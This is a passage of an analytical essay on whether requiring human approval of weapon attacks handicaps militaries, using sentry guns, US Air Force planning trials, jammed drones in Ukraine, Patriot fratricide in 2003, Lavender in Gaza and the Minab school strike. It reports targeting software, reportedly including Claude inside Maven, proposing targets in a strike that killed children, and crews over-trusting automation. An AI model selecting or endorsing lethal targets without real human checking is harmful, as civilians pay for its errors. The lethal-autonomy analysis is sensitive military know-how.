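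Against slower attackers, buyers have chosen to require human approval. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can detect a person up to 3 km away in daylight. Somebody running at 5 metres per second would need ten minutes to cover that distance. The maker designed the gun to work autonomously, but customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company told SIPRI, for its study, that every user had set the gun to require human approval. This is a small sample from one manufacturer, but it makes sense because approval is almost no handicap when an operator has ten minutes to decide.

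### Planned strikes

Most attacks on land targets look more like the sentry gun than the ship. American air forces usually plan strikes on a cycle of about 72 hours, in which staff find targets, check them, match them with weapons and arrange tankers and escorts. If a commander takes ten minutes over the final approval, that is about 0.2% of the cycle, so removing the approval would make no visible difference to the campaign.

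The time approval takes matters more when a target is about to move. Suppose a drone spots a mobile missile launcher that will leave in 20 minutes. If approval takes two minutes, it uses a tenth of the available time, which could decide whether the launcher escapes. Approval could take much longer if the request has to pass through several headquarters. Slow approval is often a problem with the chain of command. A force can shorten that chain by delegating the decision to a weapon, but it can also let a more junior officer decide, which keeps a person in the loop.

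### People, software and mixed teams

The US Air Force has tried to measure how much software could speed up the planning itself. Its DASH trials (short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) give software teams about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons. The Air Force said the software in the first trial, in the summer of 2025, made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

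The second, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews work without help and then built their tools, and the organizers compared how crews did with and without the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did alone, and were about as accurate.

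Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, was less impressed with the quality of the plans. He said staff needed about 16 minutes to write three plans while the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, but that not all ten would work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

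Checking for subtle errors takes up some of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than writing three by hand. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, one person would need 50 minutes to read the options for a single problem. In practice, more software will have to discard most of them first.

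The third trial, in September 2025, required whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators in simulated combat. According to the Air Force's account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), people took around 19 minutes and 48% of their options were viable. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

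This striking result answers part of the general's complaint. But it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, so it provides little evidence about the average tool. One participant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions". The simulation also didn't fully include weather, which had caused problems for the tools in the second trial. Organizers added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

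A fourth round followed in May 2026. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the exercise. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or accuracy figures for this round. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said the future "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time", and that later experiments would give people ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

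People kept the final decision in these trials, so even a rule requiring human approval would permit the tools. The trials compare a force with good planning software to one without it, so the difference between them doesn't show how much human control handicaps a force. To measure that, the Air Force would have to run the same software with and without a person approving the result, and record both the time taken and the number of bad attacks.

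Older contests are even less help because they tested flying, and a pilot or ground controller could let software steer the aircraft and still decide whether to fire. In the AlphaDogfight trials of August 2020, software beat an experienced American F-16 pilot in all five rounds of simulated close combat, but it had perfect information about where the opponent was. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then put similar software into a modified F-16, which flew against a crewed fighter in 2023 with safety pilots on board.

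### Is war as a whole getting too fast?

The broader claim, that people will soon be unable to keep up with war at all, is not new. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) recorded the suggestion that war was becoming too fast and complex for humans to direct, and replied that machines were still much worse at judgment. In a 2017 letter, more than 100 experts warned the United Nations of war "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* quotes the letter in support of the same idea. The ICRC's reply is weaker now that the best planning tool has outperformed people on viability as well as speed. But neither the warning nor the reply included measurements of how fast war had become.

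In the available figures, some steps get much faster while others stay the same. In the ship example, the faster missile leaves the defender almost two-thirds less time than the slower one. In a simulation, software cut planning from 19 minutes to less than one. But an aircraft flying at 900 km/h still takes 40 minutes to reach a target 600 km away. With 19 minutes of planning and one minute for approval, the strike takes an hour. The software cuts that to 42 minutes, and removing the approval as well cuts it to 41.

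It is harder to show that speed has given any military an advantage, and the best evidence comes from a defensive system. Israeli forces reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, when their tanks had an automatic protection system, than in Lebanon in 2006. SIPRI treats this as a sign of the system's value, which is reasonable, although the enemy and terrain also differed.

The Carney's record is more mixed. The ship engaged Houthi weapons 51 times and came home safely, so its crew was fast enough. But the attacks went on, and a Houthi missile hit an oil tanker the day before the ship reached Florida. Robertson worried more about ammunition than time, and the crew began using its five-inch gun on predictable targets to save missiles. The fighting in the Red Sea also didn't test crews against coordinated salvos, when people are most likely to fall behind. Early in 2024, Navy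 Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* noted that destroyers had mostly faced one or two targets at a time, and quoted an analyst who doubted that anyone yet knew how crews would handle such salvos.

As software speeds up the steps around a human decision, the decision takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to review a plan properly. For the target 600 km away, faster planning raises the review's share from 14% to 20%, which most commanders could accept. If an armed drone is already circling over the target, there is no flight time, and faster planning raises the share from about a third to 91%. Paul Scharre's prediction that competition for speed will push people out of the loop is most plausible when weapons are already in place and planning is almost instant. A commander could approve the plan unread, which would save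 the ten minutes without breaking a rule that requires human approval.

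## Jammed radio links and too few operators

An operator cannot approve an attack if the radio link is down, even with ten minutes to review it. Both armies in Ukraine jam each other's drones, and the loss of these links seems to have been a stronger reason than speed for letting software take over part of the attack.

### What a jammer does

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. The pilot has to receive the video and send commands back to the drone. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies.

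Defenders can jam a drone more easily as it nears its target, because radio power in open air falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot sits 10 km from a tank, and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter stands beside the tank. When the drone is 200 metres from the tank, the pilot is about 50 times farther from it than the jammer is, so the noise arrives about 2,500 times stronger than the commands. The pilot therefore tends to lose control during the final approach, when steering matters most.

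*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block the signal, and the video may reach the operator two or three seconds late. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 50 to 75 metres in that time, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit.

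Terminal guidance removes the need for a radio link at the end of the flight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed Bondar a module that costs $50 to $100. The pilot finds a truck in the picture and flips a switch, then one algorithm tracks the truck while another flies the drone. The company's TFL-1 module takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, so a jammer with a reach of 300 metres cuts the link only after the drone has stopped needing it. A cheap chip can handle the task, which the Institute for the Study of War (2025) lists among the predictable ones that need little processing power or memory.

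An approval rule permits this because a person has still chosen the target. Jammers also block satellite navigation, but a drone can navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps, which no common version of a human-control rule would forbid.

### The Ukrainian hit rates

The best-known figures come from Bondar's study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. She writes that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on these figures, but she did not measure either rate. Some of the companies she interviewed sell this technology.

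The baseline also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told Bondar that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed 10–15% of the time, but highly skilled operators reach 30–50%. Software with a 75% hit rate would succeed about six times as often as an ordinary pilot and about twice as often as a skilled one. Bondar says strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, although the midpoints of her two ranges imply a factor of five.

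Similar numbers circulated before Bondar's study. The Christian Science Monitor cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that drones with AI would hit about 80% of the time. Bondar's interviewees may have confirmed that prediction from experience or just repeated it.

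The operators in Bondar's study expected guided drones to land within a "reasonable impact radius", close enough to hit a tank but not necessarily its weak point. A skilled pilot with a good link might therefore destroy more targets than a guided drone would, even with a lower hit rate.

The Fourth Law, a manufacturer, advertises a smaller gain of two to four times as many hits for about 10% more money. Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data. In July 2026 Razom UA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* repeated the claim for the company's newer night drone. A seller has little reason to understate its product's performance, so the two- to fourfold figure is probably a better guide than the fivefold one.

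DroneXL (2026) reports a direct-hit rate of over 70% for the Bumblebee, a drone from one of former Google chief Eric Schmidt's ventures, but that figure comes from a sales pamphlet that a New York Times reporter obtained.

The hit rate of the HX-2, a drone made by the German company Helsing, has varied widely. A Ukrainian document recorded 5 hits in 14 attempts at the front, or 36%, according to a report in the newspaper Die Welt summarized by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi. Razom UA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* reports a rate of 88% in a 2026 exercise. Both samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The result at the front is compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 61%, while the exercise result suggests at least 66%.

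Exercises are easier than war, even when the organizers add jamming. Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* reports that the German military chief, Carsten Breuer, cited a hit rate of more than 90% in tests. Some accounts from the front are also favorable. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a video by a state-owned outlet in which soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade gave a figure of about 80%.

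The poor result at the front may be weak evidence about terminal guidance. The Kyiv Post reports that, according to a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025, the drones for Ukraine lacked the parts needed for any of their AI functions, and only 25% of the HX-2s in one regiment's tests launched. Helsing rejected the critical reports. If a quarter of a unit's drones launch and 36% of those hit, only 9% of the unit's drones hit, so a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes failed launches.

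A reporter for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) watched an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk. The motor failed to start at first, and the crew later aborted the mission under an overcast sky. The crew hit a truck on its next mission, when the reporter was not present. A sergeant in the unit said Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, had hit more than 50% of its targets in the area after a poor start. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment.

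Ukraine's use of drones is better evidence than most of these percentages. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, a drone with a range of over 200 km, in the three months to early September, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that such guidance spread through short-range FPV drones in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026. An army short of money would be unlikely to keep buying guidance that did not help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles that analysts assessed in May 2026, but calculating a hit rate would also require the number of drones Ukraine launched at such vehicles that month.

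Bondar defines last-mile navigation as guidance that starts after "the operator has confirmed the target", so the 70–80% is a success rate for drones whose targets a person chose. It shows what software can add to a human decision, but does not show what a force would gain by removing that decision.

### When choosing the target becomes expensive

A hypothetical example makes the difference clearer. Suppose that under ordinary jamming, the link lasts the whole flight 30% of the time and lasts until the pilot has picked a target 80% of the time. A weapon that needs no link finds a target on its own 90% of the time. Pilots who keep their link hit 60% of the time, and the software hits 70% of the time.

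| Who does what | Link holds, or weapon finds a target | Hits after that | Overall | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person flies the drone to the end | 30% | 60% | 18% | 5.6 |
| A person picks the target and software finishes | 80% | 70% | 56% | 1.8 |
| The weapon finds its own target | 90% | 70% | 63% | 1.6 |

Terminal guidance adds 38 percentage points, and removing the person's choice of target adds another 7. A force that must have a person choose the target therefore keeps 38 of the 45 points, or about 84% of the gain.

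Suppose the jamming is so heavy that the link survives until target selection only 20% of the time. The force that obeys the rule hits 14% of the time (20% × 70%), while the force that lets its weapons choose their own targets still hits 63% of the time. The first needs about seven drones per hit and the second needs 1.6. At $10,000 per drone, that is roughly $71,000 per hit against $16,000.

Whether the link is closer to 80% or 20% depends mainly on where it fails. A jammer that reaches 300 metres is little obstacle if the software can lock on from 500 metres. Bondar puts the average range of target recognition in combat at about 1 km. The link also doesn't have to work without interruption, because approval takes only a few seconds of contact at the right moment. A widely used Ukrainian module, the VGI-9, can hold a drone's speed, height and direction through a jammed stretch, so the pilot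 can look for a target on the other side.

Wide-area jamming is much harder to avoid. Bondar describes a 60 km-wide strip of electronic warfare systems along the Russian border, which Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross. Yet many of those drones attack refineries and airfields, which don't move. One operator told her that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan before a mission. A person can choose a refinery days in advance, so a weapon that flies there without a radio link still satisfies a rule requiring human approval.

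The rule becomes a serious handicap when a target moves, heavy jamming surrounds it for many kilometres, and operators cannot receive images of it. Trucks far behind the Russian front can meet these conditions. According to Janes, the Hornet drone's tracking system is for detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. The drone could therefore hunt trucks with or without a person choosing each one, and the advantage of operating without that person would grow as jamming increased.

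There is hardly any evidence for the 63% in the example. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that ten Ukrainian drones cut their radio links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. The claim comes from a drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Even if it is true, one test cannot establish a hit rate. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard said in 2026 that current drones had "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

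A weapon that chose its own targets would also waste some of its hits. The HX-2 can identify targets for its pilot to confirm, but the crew's commander told DW that it could not detect whether a target was already destroyed.

### How many drones one person can run

Jamming affects the success of each drone, while a shortage of operators limits how many can fly at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on offensive robot swarms, uses a formula that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

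number of machines = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each one needs attention) + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can run 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones, where the 1 is the drone the operator is currently attending to. If each drone can fly alone for 300 seconds, one person can run 21. Giving one command to a whole group raises the number further, since the operator's 15 seconds then cover several drones.

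Measured numbers are lower than 21 robots per operator. The same paper cites earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that user studies by Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns after about 8 simulated robots, though the limit depends heavily on the task.

In a more recent test with unarmed inspection drones, *FleetScape* (2026) found that each drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds. A manual takeover after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 38 seconds, including the time to understand the situation. If every interruption took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15. Nobody was jamming these drones or shooting at them, so a combat pilot would probably manage fewer with the same software.

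At the front, a single drone can need several people. The HX-2 crew that DW visited had four people for one drone: a pilot, a navigator, a technician and an electrician. Reconnaissance pilots usually find the target for them. Software would reduce the crew to three if it did all of the pilot's work, but it would not reduce the crew if it took over only the final decision.

Automation is reducing the pilot's work. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Russian attack drone in a combat trial with 95% of the engagement automated. According to the headline of Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), the human's part was a single click. If the 95% refers to time, a ten-minute engagement takes 30 seconds of human work, and the formula gives 20 interceptors per person. But it may refer to the number of steps, and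 one successful interception doesn't show that one person can run 20 interceptors.

Terminal guidance also makes operators easier to find. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. For a country with fewer soldiers than its enemy, quick training may be worth more than a high ratio of drones to people, and it's compatible with human approval.

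Letting software do the flying seems to weaken T. X. Hammes's argument that only full autonomy can put thousands of drones in the air at once. If 1,000 drones are in the air, each on a 20-minute flight, flying them by hand takes 1,000 pilots. With 21 drones per operator, it takes 48 operators. If software handles everything except one 15-second approval per flight, one person can in principle serve 80 drones (1,185 ÷ 15 + 1), so 13 people are enough, and dropping the approval would save only those 13.

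That assumes the requests arrive evenly. If all 1,000 drones find targets within the same two minutes, each operator can approve only eight, and the force needs 125 people. A base under attack by fifty drones faces the same kind of queue, but an attacker can usually shorten its own by launching in waves. Doing so gives up some of the surprise and makes it easier for the defender to keep up.

Swarms could save the most personnel because their drones divide the work among themselves. Bondar reported in 2025 that Ukraine had run small experiments but had not fielded swarms whose drones communicate, decide and adapt together.

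### Is watching twenty drones still control?

An operator who checks 21 drones in turn, for 15 seconds each, takes 315 seconds to check them all. Between checks, each drone flies unwatched for five minutes and covers 7.5 km at 25 metres per second. If a drone picks a target and dives for 20 seconds, the operator has about an 11% chance of seeing any part of the dive. With five drones, the chance is only 47%.

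An army can use the formula to work out how many drones a person can keep flying, but a supervision rule has to be based on how many attacks that person could stop. The two numbers are the same only if nothing urgent happens between the operator's visits to each drone, so calling this arrangement "human on the loop" would overstate the operator's control.

The software could alert the operator before each dive and wait a few seconds for a veto. This would be an improvement, but it works only while the radio link does. A drone that attacks when it receives no reply becomes unsupervised once the link is jammed, while one that holds off in effect needs the operator's approval for every attack.

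Requiring approval works better than requiring supervision when radio links are jammed or drones are numerous, even though people usually think of approval as the stricter rule. An approving operator needs contact only once, before the attack, and can then give the target full attention. A supervisor needs contact throughout and has to notice when one of many drones is going wrong. Fifteen seconds may be too little to judge a target properly, however, and if it takes a minute, each person can handle only 20 drones instead of 80.

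### Cables, relays and limits set before launch

Fibre-optic cable can keep a person in control of a drone to the end of its flight. The drone unrolls a thin cable behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

Cost and weight limit the use of cable. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a typical radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. It also reports that Ukraine as a whole relies on cable far less than Russia does, so the National Guard may not be typical. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian specialist who said that adding cable to Russia's Molniya drone would reduce its range and warhead size.

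The numbers from the earlier example give a rough estimate of the cost per hit. If the cable holds 95% of the time and the pilot then hits 60% of the time, 57% of attempts succeed. With a $350 drone, each hit cost about $1,100 at the old cable price and costs about $5,000 at the new one. A radio drone with a $100 guidance module costs about $800 per hit under ordinary jamming and $3,200 under heavy jamming, or about $700 under either if it chooses its own targets. A shorter spool would be cheaper, but at these prices cable makes sense mainly where jamming is heavy and a commander cares more about hitting a particular target than about cost.

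Relays carry the radio signal around hills or closer to the target, but Bondar notes that they are not always available or reliable in battle. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, describes growing use of motherships, larger drones that carry small ones forward, as each side tries to outmaneuver the other over radio frequencies.

Better radios can also help. In a 2024 demonstration that Bondar describes, the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone 95 km into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. People could therefore choose a target deep behind the front despite jamming, though one successful demonstration by the manufacturer doesn't show how often this would work. Forces might also divide the work, with one expensive drone keeping its radio link and many cheap ones operating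 without one.

Limits set before launch don't depend on a radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry has described long-range drones that operators fly to a designated target grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). If a person has already chosen a particular fuel depot in that grid, the software only completes the attack. If the software may strike any suitable vehicle it finds there, the commander has delegated the choice of target to it within that area.

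How much control those limits preserve depends on what else is in the grid. A commander who restricts a drone to attacking tanks in an area that civilians have left has made nearly every decision that matters. Restricting it to trucks on a supply road leaves much more to the software, because civilians drive trucks too.

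## Errors that human control prevents, and those it misses

An attack on the wrong truck wastes a drone, leaves the right truck on the road, and may kill a civilian driver. Some mistakes hit the attacker's own side. *Beyond the Ban*, a 2022 article by Trabucco and Heller comparing soldiers with machines, reports that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles the United States lost in the 1991 Gulf War. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* blames a mixture of problems and mentions the added strain of a Houthi volley that came earlier than the crew expected.

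A mistake can also widen a war. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, recalls the US Air Force's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the error. China stayed out of the war, but planners could not have counted on that.

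People approved the embassy strike. Human control raises efficiency only if people catch errors that would otherwise get through, which depends on what information they have and how much time they have to check it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and probably stopped every one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But they also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

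On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

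The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF inquiry, which found many causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but should have been based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about what else was in the sky. The Army had taught Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

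US Central Command, which ran the campaign, put more weight on the transponder. Its investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On the British account, the crew decided to fire, so this was not delegation. The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" only in the sense that it was operating without a proper link to its headquarters. The crew could have held fire, but they had almost no information that gave them a reason to.

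Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's internal work on the vigilance of Patriot crews after the shootdowns. The commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

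Central Command gave a different account in a summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, grew "increasingly confident" as their reports agreed, and the centre ordered the launch. In both versions a human decision failed to stop the error, either because the officer did not understand what the order would do or because several people took agreement between similar systems as proof.

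So many friendly aircraft were flying that even very accurate software was likely to make errors. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign. If a system mistakes one flight in 20,000 for a missile, that many flights produce about two false targets. With the nine real missiles, that makes eleven engagements, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft, which is what happened. The board thought the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for airspace with many allied aircraft.

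After the second shootdown, the US Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from the fighting, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (July 2003) reported that an Army briefing recommended running the batteries manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. The Army added checks and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and crews still made the same kinds of mistake when tests departed from the script. Hawley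 concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

### A thousand proposed targets

The number of errors that human review prevents depends on how careful the review is. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the right ones, leaving 855 valid attacks and 20 wrong ones. A hurried reviewer catches only 10% of the wrong ones and rejects none of the right ones, leaving 900 valid attacks and 90 wrong ones.

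Careful review therefore costs 45 valid attacks and prevents 70 wrong ones. It also saves 115 weapons. It is worth doing if

70 × harm of a wrong attack > 45 × benefit of a valid attack

or, in other words, if a wrong attack does at least 0.64 times as much harm as a valid attack does good. An attack that kills civilians or friendly troops will usually pass that test. A cheap drone that hits a wreck may not, so an army fighting where there are no civilians could reasonably prefer the hurried reviewer.

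Changing the assumptions can reverse the balance:

| Change to the example | Valid attacks lost | Wrong attacks prevented | Harm needed for careful review to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 70 | 0.64 times the benefit of a valid attack |
| Only 10 of the 1,000 targets are wrong | About 50 | 7 | 7 times |
| The careful reviewer rejects 20% of the right targets | 180 | 70 | 2.6 times |
| A fifth of the valid targets escape during careful review | 216 | 70 | 3.1 times |
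| The careful reviewer has no better information and also catches only 10% | 45 | 0 | Careful review never pays |

Better software weakens the case for careful review. If fewer than about 67 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, careful review prevents more valid attacks than wrong ones. Review may still be worthwhile, because one of the seven wrong attacks in the second row could be on a hospital. Somebody has to decide how many valid attacks to give up to avoid that.

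The example also slightly understates the value of careful review, because a reviewer who rejects a valid target can often reconsider it later. This is usually possible with a bridge, but a parked launcher may move before it can be attacked.

In the last row, human review takes time but doesn't prevent the error, because the reviewer relies on the same information as the software. The embassy bombing and the Tornado shootdown were both partly failures of this kind.

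### Automation bias

Reviewers may also have good information and not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. A target reviewer who did the same would let through about 65 of the 100 wrong targets, which is closer to the hurried reviewer's result than to the careful one's.

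Trained officers might do better than students. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from software or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that training can help. But the participants were members of the public and were not under fire, so the experiment can't show how often an army's own officers would accept a bad target.

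The Patriot crews provide evidence about soldiers, though without a comparison group. Hawley reports that the Army's assessment identified unwarranted trust in the automation as a major contributor to the shootdowns. He had warned of this danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience, apparently because it thought less skilled people could operate a more automated system. Hawley argues that more automation requires more skill, because operators have to understand how the system works to know when it is wrong.

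He is even more doubtful about supervision. The general in charge of Army air defence training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and they get worse at the task it has taken over. A supervision rule requires this kind of watching. An approval rule doesn't, but an operator can still give approval out of habit.

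### Brief checks in Gaza

The best-known allegation about hurried review concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

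The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military and the officers agree that the software existed and that people approved the attacks. The 20-second and 10% figures come from the officers' testimony, which is serious evidence because they took part, but nobody outside the military has been able to check either figure.

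If the officers are right, they worked much like the hurried reviewer in the example, with the same proportion of wrong targets. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) describes the worry that software which finds targets faster will lead armies to attack many more. An army that halves its error rate but attacks four times as many targets makes twice as many wrong attacks.

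### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ somewhat, but most of the dead were children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials told The New York Times a military investigation had found the United States responsible. By late September the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

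The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The Pentagon has kept its investigation secret, but *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes what officials told reporters. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the American company Palantir, and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible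 for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

Maven helped choose targets in the campaign, as senior officials have said publicly. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that Anthropic's Claude worked inside Maven and the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is less certain that the software proposed the school. EconoTimes attributes that claim to Bloomberg, but sources in Semafor's March article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Both could be right, because if people left an old entry in a database, software that read it could have recommended the school as a military site.

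Nobody has published how long a person spent on this target or what that person saw, which are the most important facts for judging human control. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. His belief fits the Pentagon's policy that humans select all targets, which Defense One (2026) describes, but it doesn't establish what happened in this strike. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November elections.

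If a person did approve the target, the strike would have satisfied an approval rule, even if that person had opened only the old file, which showed part of a naval base. The reviewer might have seen the football pitch in a recent commercial image.

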